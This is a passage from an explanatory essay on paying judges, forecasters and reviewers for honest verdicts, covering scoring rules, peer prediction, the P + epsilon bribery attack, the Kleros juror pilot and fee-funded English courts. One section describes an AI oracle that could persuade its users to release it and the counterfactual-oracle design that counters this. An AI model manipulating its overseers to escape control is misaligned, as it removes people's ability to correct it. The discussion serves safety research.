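Witkowski and colleagues propose awarding the prize by lottery. With two contestants and one event, each starts with a 50% chance, and the one with the better score gains half the difference between their scores, which range from 0 to 1. If the forecasters in the example say 80% and 90% and the event happens, they score 0.96 and 0.99, so the more accurate one wins with a probability of 51.5%. Honesty is now the best strategy for both, but the lottery is close to a coin toss. They prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty does better with two contestants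 and one event. If there are many events, the organiser can run a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. For this version to work, the forecasters must see the events as unrelated, which would exclude, for example, events involving AI systems built on the same underlying model.

### Verdicts that decide what happens

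Scoring a verdict requires an outcome to compare it with, and some verdicts prevent that outcome from occurring. If a regulator blocks an AI system because a judge called it unsafe, nobody learns how it would have behaved in use.

Suppose the regulator releases any system that the judge calls at least 90% likely to be safe. It pays the judge a fixed fee and deducts 100 times the squared error for each released system. A judge who is 95% sure that a system is safe expects to lose 4.75 by saying so. If she says 80%, the regulator blocks the system and she keeps the whole fee. A different scheme can reward her for getting doubtful systems released. If she earns 100 minus that penalty for each released system and nothing for a blocked one, she can expect to earn 59 by giving a 90% rating to a system that she thinks is only 50% likely to be safe.

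A payment for blocking can balance these incentives. A judge who is exactly 90% sure that a system is safe expects 91 from releasing it, so if she receives 91 for each system she blocks, she will want to release those above 90% and block those below. But she has no reason to distinguish a system that is 80% likely to be safe from one that is 10% likely, and the regulator still never finds out whether the blocked systems were dangerous. The scheme also relies on blocking having a known, constant value.

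The problem is harder when every option is uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. It pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the option it finally chooses. The latest forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The next expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. The payments give her a reason to claim that wind has no chance, because the company then chooses solar, the worse investment by her estimate, and she earns an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

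Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with showing in 2010 that no rule for choosing an action without randomness can make full honesty strictly best for an expert. Experts have no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will try. For a market with several experts, Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, and the payer must divide the score for the chosen option by its chance. If a regulator puts a random 5% of the systems it would otherwise block into a limited trial, it must multiply the judge's scores on those systems by 20. A judge's average pay then no longer depends on whether her verdict leads to release. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if he might pick any question and gives more weight to those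 he rarely picks.

The chance can be small, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that experts don't need to know its size, as long as they trust that every option has one. Still, the regulator must sometimes release a system it believes is dangerous, and judges may doubt that it would. Rarer trials reduce the danger but make pay more erratic. A single case can be worth 2,000 instead of 100 when the chance is 5%, and 10,000 when it is 1%.

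Random choice is much easier where a bad choice does little harm. An unnecessary replication, for example, wastes only time and money. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 of the other 17 at random, so even a study with a middling price had a 2 in 17 chance of being tested.

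Several other repairs avoid random decisions:

- *Use a substitute outcome.* *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists outcomes measured before the decision among the known repairs. A second team could test every AI system in a closed environment, for example, and the regulator could score the judge against its results. This costs more, and the judge learns to predict the test, which may differ from behaviour in use.
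- *Ask several judges at once.* In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report without seeing what the others have said. Nobody can be certain which decision will follow, and this uncertainty can do the work of a random choice. It disappears if the judges talk to each other or if one of them always decides the result.
- *Make judges compete.* *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) pays two or more experts so that one gains exactly what the others lose, and takes the option that looks best in any expert's forecast. Steering the decision towards an easily predicted option then gains an expert nothing, because the rival can predict it just as well. The payer has to hire at least two experts who can judge the same question.

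The payer can also ask one expert what to do instead of asking for forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest giving that expert a percentage of the profit, so that the expert wants the payer to choose well. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any payment that reliably produces the best recommendation must amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the payer's project.

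Rewarding an expert for accuracy would distort their recommendations, because they would recommend whichever action has the most predictable outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare a good action that leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability and a bad action that always leads to the same one. With four outcomes, an honest forecast earns a quadratic score of 0.25 for the good action and 1 for the bad action. The principal can therefore reward the expert for revealing the recommended action's average value, but not the probability of each outcome. A principal who consults several experts also should not let any of them bet against the project, because that expert would profit from giving bad advice.

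Paying a judge in shares suits a company that wants profit. A regulator wants public safety, which nobody trades, so tying a judge's pay to it raises the valuation problem that Landes and Posner called intractable. Shares in the AI developer would be easy to provide, but they would align the judge's interests with the developer's instead of the public's.

### Interests outside the score

Even if the truth always comes out, a score can influence only someone who has nothing larger at stake. Under the quadratic rule, small lies cost very little. A judge who thinks a system is 85% likely to be safe can report 90% to meet the threshold and lose only 0.25 on average, so even a little goodwill from a client could change the verdict. A plain bonus has a similar weakness in close cases, since a reviewer who is 51% sure loses on average only 2% of the bonus by stating the opposite.

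Increasing payments to outweigh outside incentives soon becomes impractical. The auditor in the earlier example lost 200,000 on average by reporting a violation. To deter that auditor from misstating a probability by five percentage points, the quadratic rule would need a maximum payment of 80 million.

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) instead proposes compensation rules that reimburse the expert for whatever the principal's decision costs her. She then no longer cares which decision follows, and the score gives her a reason to report honestly. But the principal has to know what the expert stands to lose, and in the auditor's case would have to match the client's 200,000. It is cheaper to cut the tie between auditor and client, as Gujarat did before it added pay for accuracy.

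### Rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an extreme case of an outside interest. Their oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assume that it is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade its users to release it from their control. They also assume that release would bring it the highest possible reward, so no reward for accuracy could exceed it.

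A *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure", which hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle receives nothing, and its operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore cannot gain by manipulating readers, and its best strategy is to state what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

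Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody read the prediction, each company made a fixed profit, from 0 to 25. When people did read it, the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, as if investors had reacted to the news. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions, but not on the ones people read.

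The main objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) is that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a forecast for a world in which they never read it describes the wrong world. The alternative is a forecast that comes true once people have read it. For the company that would have made 6 if nobody had read the forecast, that number is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. But publishing this forecast raises the company's profit by 4.5, so the forecaster has partly created the result. Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers, and an oracle that chooses among them is choosing what will happen. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) would leave that choice to a separate part of the system that follows explicit, auditable criteria.

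A warning should often predict what would happen if nobody read it. A government that asks which bridge will fail wants to know which one would fail without repairs, so that it can prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about identifying future risks.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, its users must ask a hundred questions for each one that trains it. They also lose the erased answers, and they can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Somebody must still find out the truth after an erasure, so an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give useful answers only if doctors then test the treatment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*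 avoids losing answers by having erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model, but the answers then depend on how well that model predicts a world in which nobody reads them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers known to be safe, and whose answers people always read. It could, for example, recommend a research project to fund. To judge the recommendation, the funder would also pay for another project chosen at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its recommended project did. As with random trials of blocked AI systems, the funder pays for a choice it would not otherwise have made so that it has a comparison.

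A payer could adapt erasure to human reviewers by sealing a random share of their verdicts, deciding those cases in some other way and paying for accuracy only on them. That would remove the temptation to steer a decision to earn a better score, but an auditor would still want to keep the client, who reads all the other verdicts. The counterfactual oracle is safe in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model because its only objective is its reward, which is zero whenever someone reads its answer.

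## Paying for agreement when the truth never comes out

Many judgements can never be scored against an outcome. No later event will settle whether a referee was right to call a paper dull or a rater was right to call an answer rude. The payer can only compare such reports with other people's reports.

The simplest scheme, *output agreement*, pays two people when they give the same answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) traces it to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish built in 2004. Two players saw the same image and scored when they typed the same label, which gave researchers a cheap supply of labelled images. The game banned some words and paired players at random so that they could not collude. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx is better off typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

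The same thing happens to a reviewer who finds a flaw that others may miss. Suppose one item in ten is flawed, and a reviewer sees a flaw in 80% of the flawed items and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones. She then sees a flaw in 17% of all items. Two reviewers examine each item separately, and the payer gives each of them 1 if their verdicts match.

Each reviewer sees a flaw in 17% of items, and both see one in 7.3% (6.4% are flawed items that both catch, and 0.9% are sound items that both misjudge). A reviewer who has just seen a flaw therefore expects an honest colleague to report one only 43% of the time (7.3/17). Reporting the flaw earns her 0.43 on average, and calling the item sound earns 0.57. If both reviewers work this out, they will call everything sound, match every time and stop looking at the items.

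Economists call such a pattern an *uninformative equilibrium* because nobody gains by being the only one to change, and the reports have nothing to do with the items. A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. The majority of a large honest panel would be right about almost every item, but a reviewer who sees a flaw thinks there is only an 8/17, or 47%, chance that the item is flawed, so she would still think a majority for "sound" more likely.

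### Paying more for rare agreement

Matching fails here because "flawed" is a rare report. The payer can compensate by dividing each match by how common the report is. Honest reviewers say "flawed" 17% of the time and "sound" 83% of the time, so a match on "flawed" pays 1/0.17 = 5.88 and a match on "sound" pays 1/0.83 = 1.20. If the other reviewer is honest, the average payments are:

| What the reviewer saw | Pay for saying "flawed" | Pay for saying "sound" |
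|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 2.53 | 0.69 |
| No flaw | 0.69 | 1.06 |

Honesty is now the best reply in both cases and earns 1.31 per item on average. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) develops this approach for reviewers who start with the same beliefs. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that the approach makes a weaker assumption than plain matching. Plain matching works only if a reviewer who sees a flaw thinks the other reviewer probably saw one too. The scaled version only requires her to think this more likely than she would if she had seen no flaw. Here, she puts the chance at 43% after seeing a flaw and 12% after seeing none.

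But if all the reviewers always say "flawed", every match pays 5.88, more than four times what they would earn by reporting honestly. The payer could prevent this by recalculating the frequencies from the latest reports. A verdict that everyone always gives then has a frequency of 100%, and a match on it pays only 1.

Reviewers can also beat that version by coordinating on something easy to see. Suppose half the items have long descriptions, and every reviewer calls those flawed and the rest sound. The reviewers always agree, and because each verdict has a frequency of one half, each match pays 2. They earn more than honest reviewers without examining the items.

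### Subtracting agreement across different items

When each reviewer handles several items, the payer can estimate how often two reviewers would agree by habit alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use this estimate to remove the reward for blind agreement. In the simplest version of their scheme, two reviewers each earn 1 if they agree about an item they both examined. The payer then compares their verdicts on two other items, a different one for each reviewer, and deducts 1 if those verdicts match.

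Reviewers who always say "flawed" agree on the shared item and on the different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Reviewers who toss coins also earn zero on average, even if the coins come up "flawed" at the right rate. Honest reviewers agree about the same item 80.6% of the time (7.3% on "flawed" and 73.3% on "sound") and about two different items 0.17² + 0.83², or 71.8%, of the time. They earn the difference, which averages 0.088 per item.

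A reviewer who sees a flaw no longer wants to hide it. If she says "flawed", she has a 43% chance of matching the colleague's verdict on this item and a 17% chance of a deduction for matching the colleague's verdict on another item, so she gains 0.26 on average. If she says "sound", those chances are 57% and 83%, so she loses 0.26 on average.

These rewards are small, so the payer has to multiply them to make effort worthwhile. If examining an item costs the reviewer 20, the multiplier must be at least 20/0.088, or about 227. She can then gain or lose 227 on a single item, and earns 20 on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each reward before multiplying, so that nobody ever owes money, but this raises the payer's average bill to 247 per item. Rarer flaws require a larger multiplier. If only one item in a hundred is flawed, the average reward for honesty is 0.0097 and the multiplier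 must exceed 2,000.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, though some pay the same. For example, reviewers also earn 0.088 if they all report the opposite of what they see. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that, for a large class of schemes whose designer doesn't know the reviewers' starting beliefs, honesty can never pay more than every such swap of labels. This is probably a minor worry, since reviewers would have to agree on the swap and would gain nothing from it.

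Coordination on an easy feature is more serious. Reviewers who condemn every item with a long description agree on every shared item and on half of the different ones, so they earn 0.5, nearly six times what honest reviewers earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof excludes this because it assumes that a reviewer who makes no effort can only guess at random. It also assumes that reviewers don't know whom the payer will compare them with. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes studied coordination on uninformative signals in simulations based on three million peer assessments from the online-course platform edX.

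Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each item has some chance, however small, of going to a reviewer who reports truthfully and is right more than half the time. The payer doesn't need to know who that reviewer is.

Instead of paying for agreement, the payer could check a few cases directly. Dasgupta and Ghosh reject random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort. Lehmann argues that scoring against the truth is better wherever the payer can sometimes establish it, because honesty then pays whatever the other reviewers do. But rarer checks need larger stakes, so the choice depends largely on how much money can be staked on a single case.

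The original scheme covers only two possible verdicts. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extends it to more, and guarantees that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that reviewers who skip the work always earn less. For this to work, the designer must know whether each pair of observations tends to occur together or apart, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows. Parkes and colleagues also offer a version that estimates this from many reports, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

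Reviewers also tend to see more than they can report. One may notice a faint scratch and another a deep crack, but both must choose between "flawed" and "sound". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models reviewers who observe a point on a continuous scale and report "yes" above some threshold. For several well-known schemes, most of the equilibria in the simpler theory disappear, so a payer can't count on reviewers to use the intended threshold.

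### Peer prediction and the truth serum

These schemes build on two earlier proposals for a single question. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) calls the first *peer prediction*. A reviewer gives only her verdict, and the payer uses it to derive a forecast of the next reviewer's verdict. The payer then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

In the running example, "flawed" implies a 43% chance that the next reviewer will also say "flawed", and "sound" implies a 12% chance. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of 100, the payments are:

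| Her report | The other says "flawed" | The other says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 67 | 82 |
| "Sound" | 22 | 99 |

A reviewer who saw a flaw expects to earn 75.5 if she reports it and 65.7 if she calls the item sound. Under the scoring rule, her expected payment is highest when the payer uses the right forecast, which happens only if she reports what she saw. Miller and colleagues also show how to scale the payments to compensate reviewers for their effort.

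The payer needs to know a great deal to fill in this table, including how common flaws are and how often reviewers miss or imagine them. The reviewers must hold the same beliefs. There are also uninformative equilibria. Honest reviewers earn 87 on average, but if everyone always says "sound", everyone earns 99. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that when there are two possible observations and reviewers are alike, a designer can choose the scoring rule and modify the scheme so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium.

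*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed the need for the payer to know the reviewers' starting beliefs. Under Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, each reviewer gives a verdict and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted receive high scores.

Suppose a large group examines one item. Those who see a flaw predict that 43% of the others will report one, and those who see none predict 12%. If the item is flawed, 80% report a flaw and the average prediction is 37%, so "flawed" is surprisingly common and scores well. If the item is sound, 10% report a flaw and the average prediction is 15%, so "flawed" scores badly. A reviewer who has seen a flaw thinks the two cases are about equally likely, but "flawed" exceeds the average prediction in the first case by much more than it falls short in the second. She should therefore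 report the flaw even if she expects to be in the minority.

The method still assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and differs only in what they observe. Lehmann points out that public data often show people starting from very different beliefs. The original version also needs many respondents, because the payer has to compare predictions with actual frequencies. Later versions need only two or three respondents, but they may give up other protections. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, respondents in one of these versions earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer every time.

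Other designs try to make uninformative reports unprofitable. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), people forecast in turn and the payer scores them against later forecasts. Everyone giving the same uninformative answer is still an equilibrium, but no one after the first person earns anything from it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to evaluating and training language models.

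### How people respond to these payments

Even when honesty is an equilibrium, people may not play it. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction scheme. Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game about children collecting sweets. Each child secretly receives an M&M or a gummy bear from one of two kinds of house, which give them out in different proportions. A clown then asks what each child received and pays according to everyone's claims. Most groups of three or four played 20 rounds without being able to talk, though they could see a summary of earlier claims.

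Under the first payment rule, players earned an average of $0.91 a round when everyone was honest and $1.50 when everyone claimed M&M's. By the end, about 46% of the groups were always claiming M&M's and about 5% were honest. When Gao and colleagues paid $1.50 for either unanimous claim, 36% of the groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some players said afterwards that they did this deliberately.

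Gao and colleagues then made easy coordination unattractive. One rule paid $0.15 for a unanimous claim, compared with an average of $0.50 for honesty. Few groups settled on a unanimous claim, but none became honest as a group. In a final version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds told the truth throughout.

This comparison favours flat pay. The players had only to look at a sweet on a screen, so answering honestly took far less effort than reading a difficult paper does. Players also knew from the instructions that false claims were acceptable, and repeated rounds gave them time to learn each other's habits. The experiment still casts doubt on the hope, which Gao and colleagues attribute to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, that people will naturally choose the honest equilibrium.

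Most experiments on Prelec's method don't test whether its payment formula encourages honesty, because researchers usually leave the formula unexplained and just tell people that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" because it depends on people believing the claim and would work just as well without a formula. The claim can also be false, since honesty may not pay best if others lie.

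The statement that honesty pays does seem to make people more honest. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann describes, people gave 44% of their earnings to charity when the gift was real and said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Those who had heard the statement said they would give 47%. In a similar study by Barrage and Lee, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the statement lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out the statement and showed people their scores instead. They gradually stopped claiming to recognise invented names, which is better evidence for the formula itself.

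Paying people to match a trusted group has also worked. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to make forecasts and told some of them that they would earn the most by predicting the answers of proven forecasters. Lehmann reports that these people were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive, and about as accurate as those paid according to the real outcomes. But these people probably assumed that the proven forecasters would be close to the truth, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary reviewers who are paid to match each other.

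Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of them for practical use yet. He blames the schemes' complexity, since an incentive cannot influence people who don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

### Bribes for decisive votes

In all these schemes the reviewers care only about what the payer offers, but an outsider who wants a particular verdict can make a competing offer. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a panel can be cheaper to buy than a single person, even though the outsider has to buy several votes instead of one.

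In his example, three neighbours own a green area, and a developer wants it for a very low price. Suppose that each would lose 1,000 from the sale, which needs two votes. The developer promises each of them 1 for voting yes, plus another 1,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. A neighbour can reason as follows:

- If the other two vote no, the sale fails anyway, and a yes earns 1.
- If the other two vote yes, the sale goes through anyway, and a yes earns 1.
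- If the other two split, a yes causes the sale and a loss of 1,000, but it earns 1,001.

Voting yes is best in every case, so all three neighbours vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the developer buys the decision for 3. Buying it from a sole owner with the same preferences would have cost just over 1,000. Discussing the offer beforehand doesn't help the neighbours unless they can make binding agreements, because without them each still gains by voting yes.

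The result holds for committees of any size and for any majority short of unanimity. It fails under unanimity because every yes vote is then needed. The briber must also be able to see how each person voted, make promises that voters believe and have no rival. Dal Bó suggests this could explain why some interest groups get political favours worth far more than they spend, but he doesn't test whether they use such promises.

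Secret votes make bribery more expensive, because the developer can then reward the neighbours only for the final decision and has to compensate two of them, at a cost of about 2,000. A guilty conscience also raises the price, because a voter then has to be compensated for voting the wrong way even when the vote changes nothing. If each person needs 100 to make up for the guilt, the three votes cost 300, still much less than the 1,100 for a sole owner. If each needs 5,000, bribing the committee costs 12,000 and bribing a sole owner costs 6,000.

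Secrecy has a drawback when voters answer to somebody, because it hides who voted badly. In Dal Bó's three-person model, secret votes make bribery more expensive unless being held to account for a bad vote hurts the voter more than twice as much as the bad decision itself. Beyond that point secrecy adds no protection, and public votes let the voters' constituents replace the corrupt members. Another defence is to let any member demand a unanimous vote. The developer would then have to pay about 3,000, but each member could also block decisions that everyone else wanted.

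### The P + epsilon attack

Dal Bó's neighbours take the bribe even though they dislike the sale. When a panel pays its members for voting with the majority, the outsider can use that payment to corrupt the vote. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the method in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credited it to Andrew Miller. P is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

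Suppose the panel has to decide whether one item is flawed, and it is. Members of the majority earn 100 each and the others earn nothing. The item's maker promises 101 to anyone who votes "sound", payable only if "flawed" wins. Each voter now faces these payments:

| Majority verdict | Pay for voting "flawed" | Pay for voting "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 100 | 101 |
| "Sound" | 0 | 100 |

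Voting "sound" earns more in both cases, so everyone who cares only about money does it. "Sound" then wins, and the maker owes nothing. Voters only have to trust the promise, which the maker can guarantee with a smart contract. They don't have to expect the attack to succeed, because the maker bears the cost if it fails.

The maker needs enough money to back the promise, even if the contract never pays. Buterin notes that a deposit can make this requirement much larger. Paul Sztorc, who designed a similar voting system, proposed that voters in the minority should lose more of their deposits when the vote is closer. If a minority voter can lose 10,000, the maker has to promise more than 10,100 to each voter. A rich attacker could still win without paying anything. An honest reviewer who reports a flaw that most others miss also loses more when deposits are large, which strengthens the original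 temptation to stay silent.

Appeals can have a similar effect. If a later vote decides who earned the reward in an earlier one, the attacker has to corrupt the later vote too, and then the one after that. But if voters expect the attacker to buy some distant round outright, they have a reason to vote the attacker's way in every round before it. Buterin therefore thinks corrupting thousands of rounds would cost little more than corrupting one.

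He also considers a counter-attack in which voters agree to split 51 to 49, so that the truth wins and the minority collects the bribes. But each voter would rather be among the 49, and the agreement collapses if enough of them switch.

Secret ballots are hard to enforce on a blockchain. Voters can seal their votes until everyone has voted, but a briber can wait to pay until the votes are opened. A voter can also prove a commitment in advance. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* describes a juror who signs a smart contract that destroys the juror's own deposit unless the vote goes a certain way.

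*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even a vote that simply pays the majority may be somewhat resistant to bribery, because a rival can outbid the attacker. It considers other defences probably better, such as paying voters in a token that would lose value if the system proved corrupt, as the oracle UMA does. But a voter who holds few tokens bears little of that loss. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* makes this argument about blockchain miners, who check transactions for a reward. When mining power is spread among many small miners, each one's choice hardly affects whether an attack succeeds, and most of the harm falls on others.

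Buterin points out that Bitcoin's miners are open to the same attack in theory, yet Bitcoin has survived. He suggests that paying voters who side with the majority may also work in practice, perhaps because enough people are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of succeeding.

### Bribing the jurors of Kleros

Kleros, a court that runs on Ethereum, invited people to attack it in a 2018 pilot. It draws jurors at random from people who deposit its token, PNK, and jurors who vote against the final outcome lose part of their deposit to those who voted with it. In the pilot, people submitted pictures of "doges" (Shiba Inu dogs from an internet meme) to a list, and others could challenge them. Kleros' *Doges on Trial* reports 1,035 images, 135 disputes and 905 votes by 23 October. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* says the organisers offered 2 ether, Ethereum's currency, to anyone who got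 a cat onto the list, and later raised the prize to 50.

Some attackers wrote on their pictures that they would share the prize with jurors, but few jurors accepted. Others used P + epsilon bribes backed by smart contracts. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports that jurors cast 163 votes in rounds where the contract guaranteed the bribe, and only 33 (20%) were for the outcome the briber wanted. In one case the briber won the first two rounds. A community member then appealed, and in the third round, where the contract offered no bribe, the cat picture lost 14 to 0.

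Kleros' payment rule also made the attack more expensive. A juror who is the only honest member of a panel can collect all the others' lost deposits if an appeal reverses the verdict, and a briber has to beat that prize for every juror. The money needed therefore grows roughly with the square of the panel's size. One attacker avoided this by offering to pay only in whichever round proved final. The pilot allowed at most five appeals, so jurors in the sixth round knew that the offer applied to them. They cast 24 of their 122 votes for the cat.

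Kleros calculates that such a low figure would be extremely unlikely if half of the deposited tokens belonged to people willing to take the bribe. But this calculation treats the votes as independent, when only 49 addresses had deposited tokens and most jurors whom Kleros drew repeatedly in these cases always voted the same way. The largest depositor in a typical session held 32% of the tokens. Kleros concedes that its first jurors may have wanted the project to succeed, or may not have understood or trusted the contracts. Several said that the bribes were too small, so the pilot does not show how jurors would have responded to a larger offer.

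About 70% of votes in the pilot were for "not doge", but Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* estimates that the lazy strategy of always voting that way would have lost money. Most cases were unanimous, which left no losing deposits to share, and a juror using the strategy would have lost deposits in the others. Jurors could see earlier votes, but Kleros found no convincing sign that they copied the majority.

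Predicting the majority can still conflict with giving one's own opinion. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects that this kind of system rewards jurors for predicting the majority's decision, whether or not they can justify it independently. Kleros gives a portrait of a doge of Venice as an example. A juror who knows that Venice's rulers held this title might vote "not doge" because she expects the others not to know it. Text on the picture seemed to help in one such case, and Kleros concludes that good evidence matters partly because each juror learns from it what the others know.

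Pictures with both a dog and a cat caused a similar problem. Under the rules, jurors had to decide only whether the image contained a doge, and these images did. Jurors disagreed at first, and two of the 11 images got onto the list. Jurors gradually became less willing to vote "doge", and most of the later cases were unanimous rejections.

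## Court records: what judges did when they lived on fees

The judges of England's main courts lived partly on litigants' fees for centuries, and during that time they shaped the law of contract and personal injury. Parliament ended the fees in steps in 1799 and 1825, so researchers can compare rulings before and after. *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law* (Klerman, 2007) makes this comparison to look for the favouritism towards plaintiffs that Landes and Posner had predicted.

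### Three courts and one choice

By 1600 a plaintiff could take nearly any dispute about property, contract or tort (a wrong such as a negligent injury) to the King's Bench, the Common Pleas or the Exchequer. The defendant could not move the case to another of these courts. Until the mid-nineteenth century no system of appeals let one court fully review another's decisions, so each could develop its own law.

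Litigants paid a fee at every stage of a case. Some fees went to the judges and some to the clerks, but the chief judge usually appointed the clerks and could sell the posts or give them to relatives. John Fyneux, who presided over the King's Bench from 1495 to 1525, made his son-in-law chief clerk. In those years the court introduced many changes that brought it more cases.

A parliamentary report of 1798 shows what the fees were worth:

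| Judge, 1797 | Salary | Fees | Fees as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Justice, King's Bench | £4,000 | £2,399 | 37% |
| Other judges, King's Bench | £2,400 | £554 | 19% |
| Chief Justice, Common Pleas | £3,500 | £2,025 | 37% |
| Other judges, Common Pleas (average) | £2,400 | £411 | 15% |
| Chief Baron, Exchequer | £3,500 | £323 | 8% |
| Other barons, Exchequer (average) | £2,400 | £356 | 13% |

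Fees had probably mattered more in earlier centuries. In 1524–25 the ordinary judges of the King's Bench and Common Pleas earned an average of £120 in salary and £248 in fees, though Klerman considers the early figures much less reliable.

The contract law of these courts was harsh on defendants. A debtor who repaid a loan but forgot to get a written receipt or cancel the bond might have to pay again. Mistake was no defence, and the courts enforced penalty clauses in full. Relief came from Parliament, which restricted penalty clauses in 1697 and 1705, and from the Court of Chancery, which could order a plaintiff to stop a case in another court. Defendants who asked Chancery for such an order paid it fees, so it had a reason to invent defences. Klerman concedes a simpler possible explanation for the common-law courts' harshness, which is that they relied on lay juries and may have found complicated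 defences too hard to handle.

### Why both courts end up favouring plaintiffs

Judges who want more cases may not favour plaintiffs, because a rule that makes plaintiffs certain to win may persuade people to behave better or to settle, and so reduce the number of cases. Klerman shows with a simple model that competition can still produce such a rule.

Suppose the King's Bench and the Common Pleas each choose between a rule that favours plaintiffs and one that favours defendants. Plaintiffs go wherever the rule is better for them, and divide evenly if the rules are the same. If both courts favour defendants, there are 100 cases a year. If either court favours plaintiffs, the total falls to 60. The courts then receive these numbers of cases, with the King's Bench first:

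| | Common Pleas favours defendants | Common Pleas favours plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| King's Bench favours defendants | 50 and 50 | 0 and 60 |
| King's Bench favours plaintiffs | 60 and 0 | 30 and 30 |

The two courts would do best if both favoured defendants, but either could then take all 60 cases by switching to favour plaintiffs. Both therefore favour plaintiffs and end up with 30 cases each. If favouring plaintiffs increases litigation, the courts have even more reason to do it.

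Competing courts can end up with a rule that cuts the total to 40 cases, even though a court that already has 50 would lose cases by switching to it directly. They can reach it in steps because courts usually have more than two rules to choose from. Suppose two courts start with 50 cases each under ordinary negligence, which requires an injured person to prove that the defendant was careless. One court could move to "slight negligence", which requires less proof and produces 60 cases in total, and take them all. Its rival could then adopt strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and take all 40 of the cases that remain. The courts finish with strict liability and 20 cases each.

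Klerman's general proof assumes that no single pro-plaintiff change in the rules cuts the total number of cases by half or more. If each case is worth anything to a judge, both courts then adopt the most pro-plaintiff rule available. The size of the fee doesn't matter because a court whose rule is less favourable to plaintiffs than its rival's gets no cases. If judges dislike work, the result reverses, and they compete to drive plaintiffs away.

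The size of the fee matters if judges also care about what the law says. They then move the law towards plaintiffs only as long as the fee outweighs their dislike of the rule they have to apply. Removing a large enough fee should move the law back towards defendants, even if judges still enjoy the prestige of a busy court.

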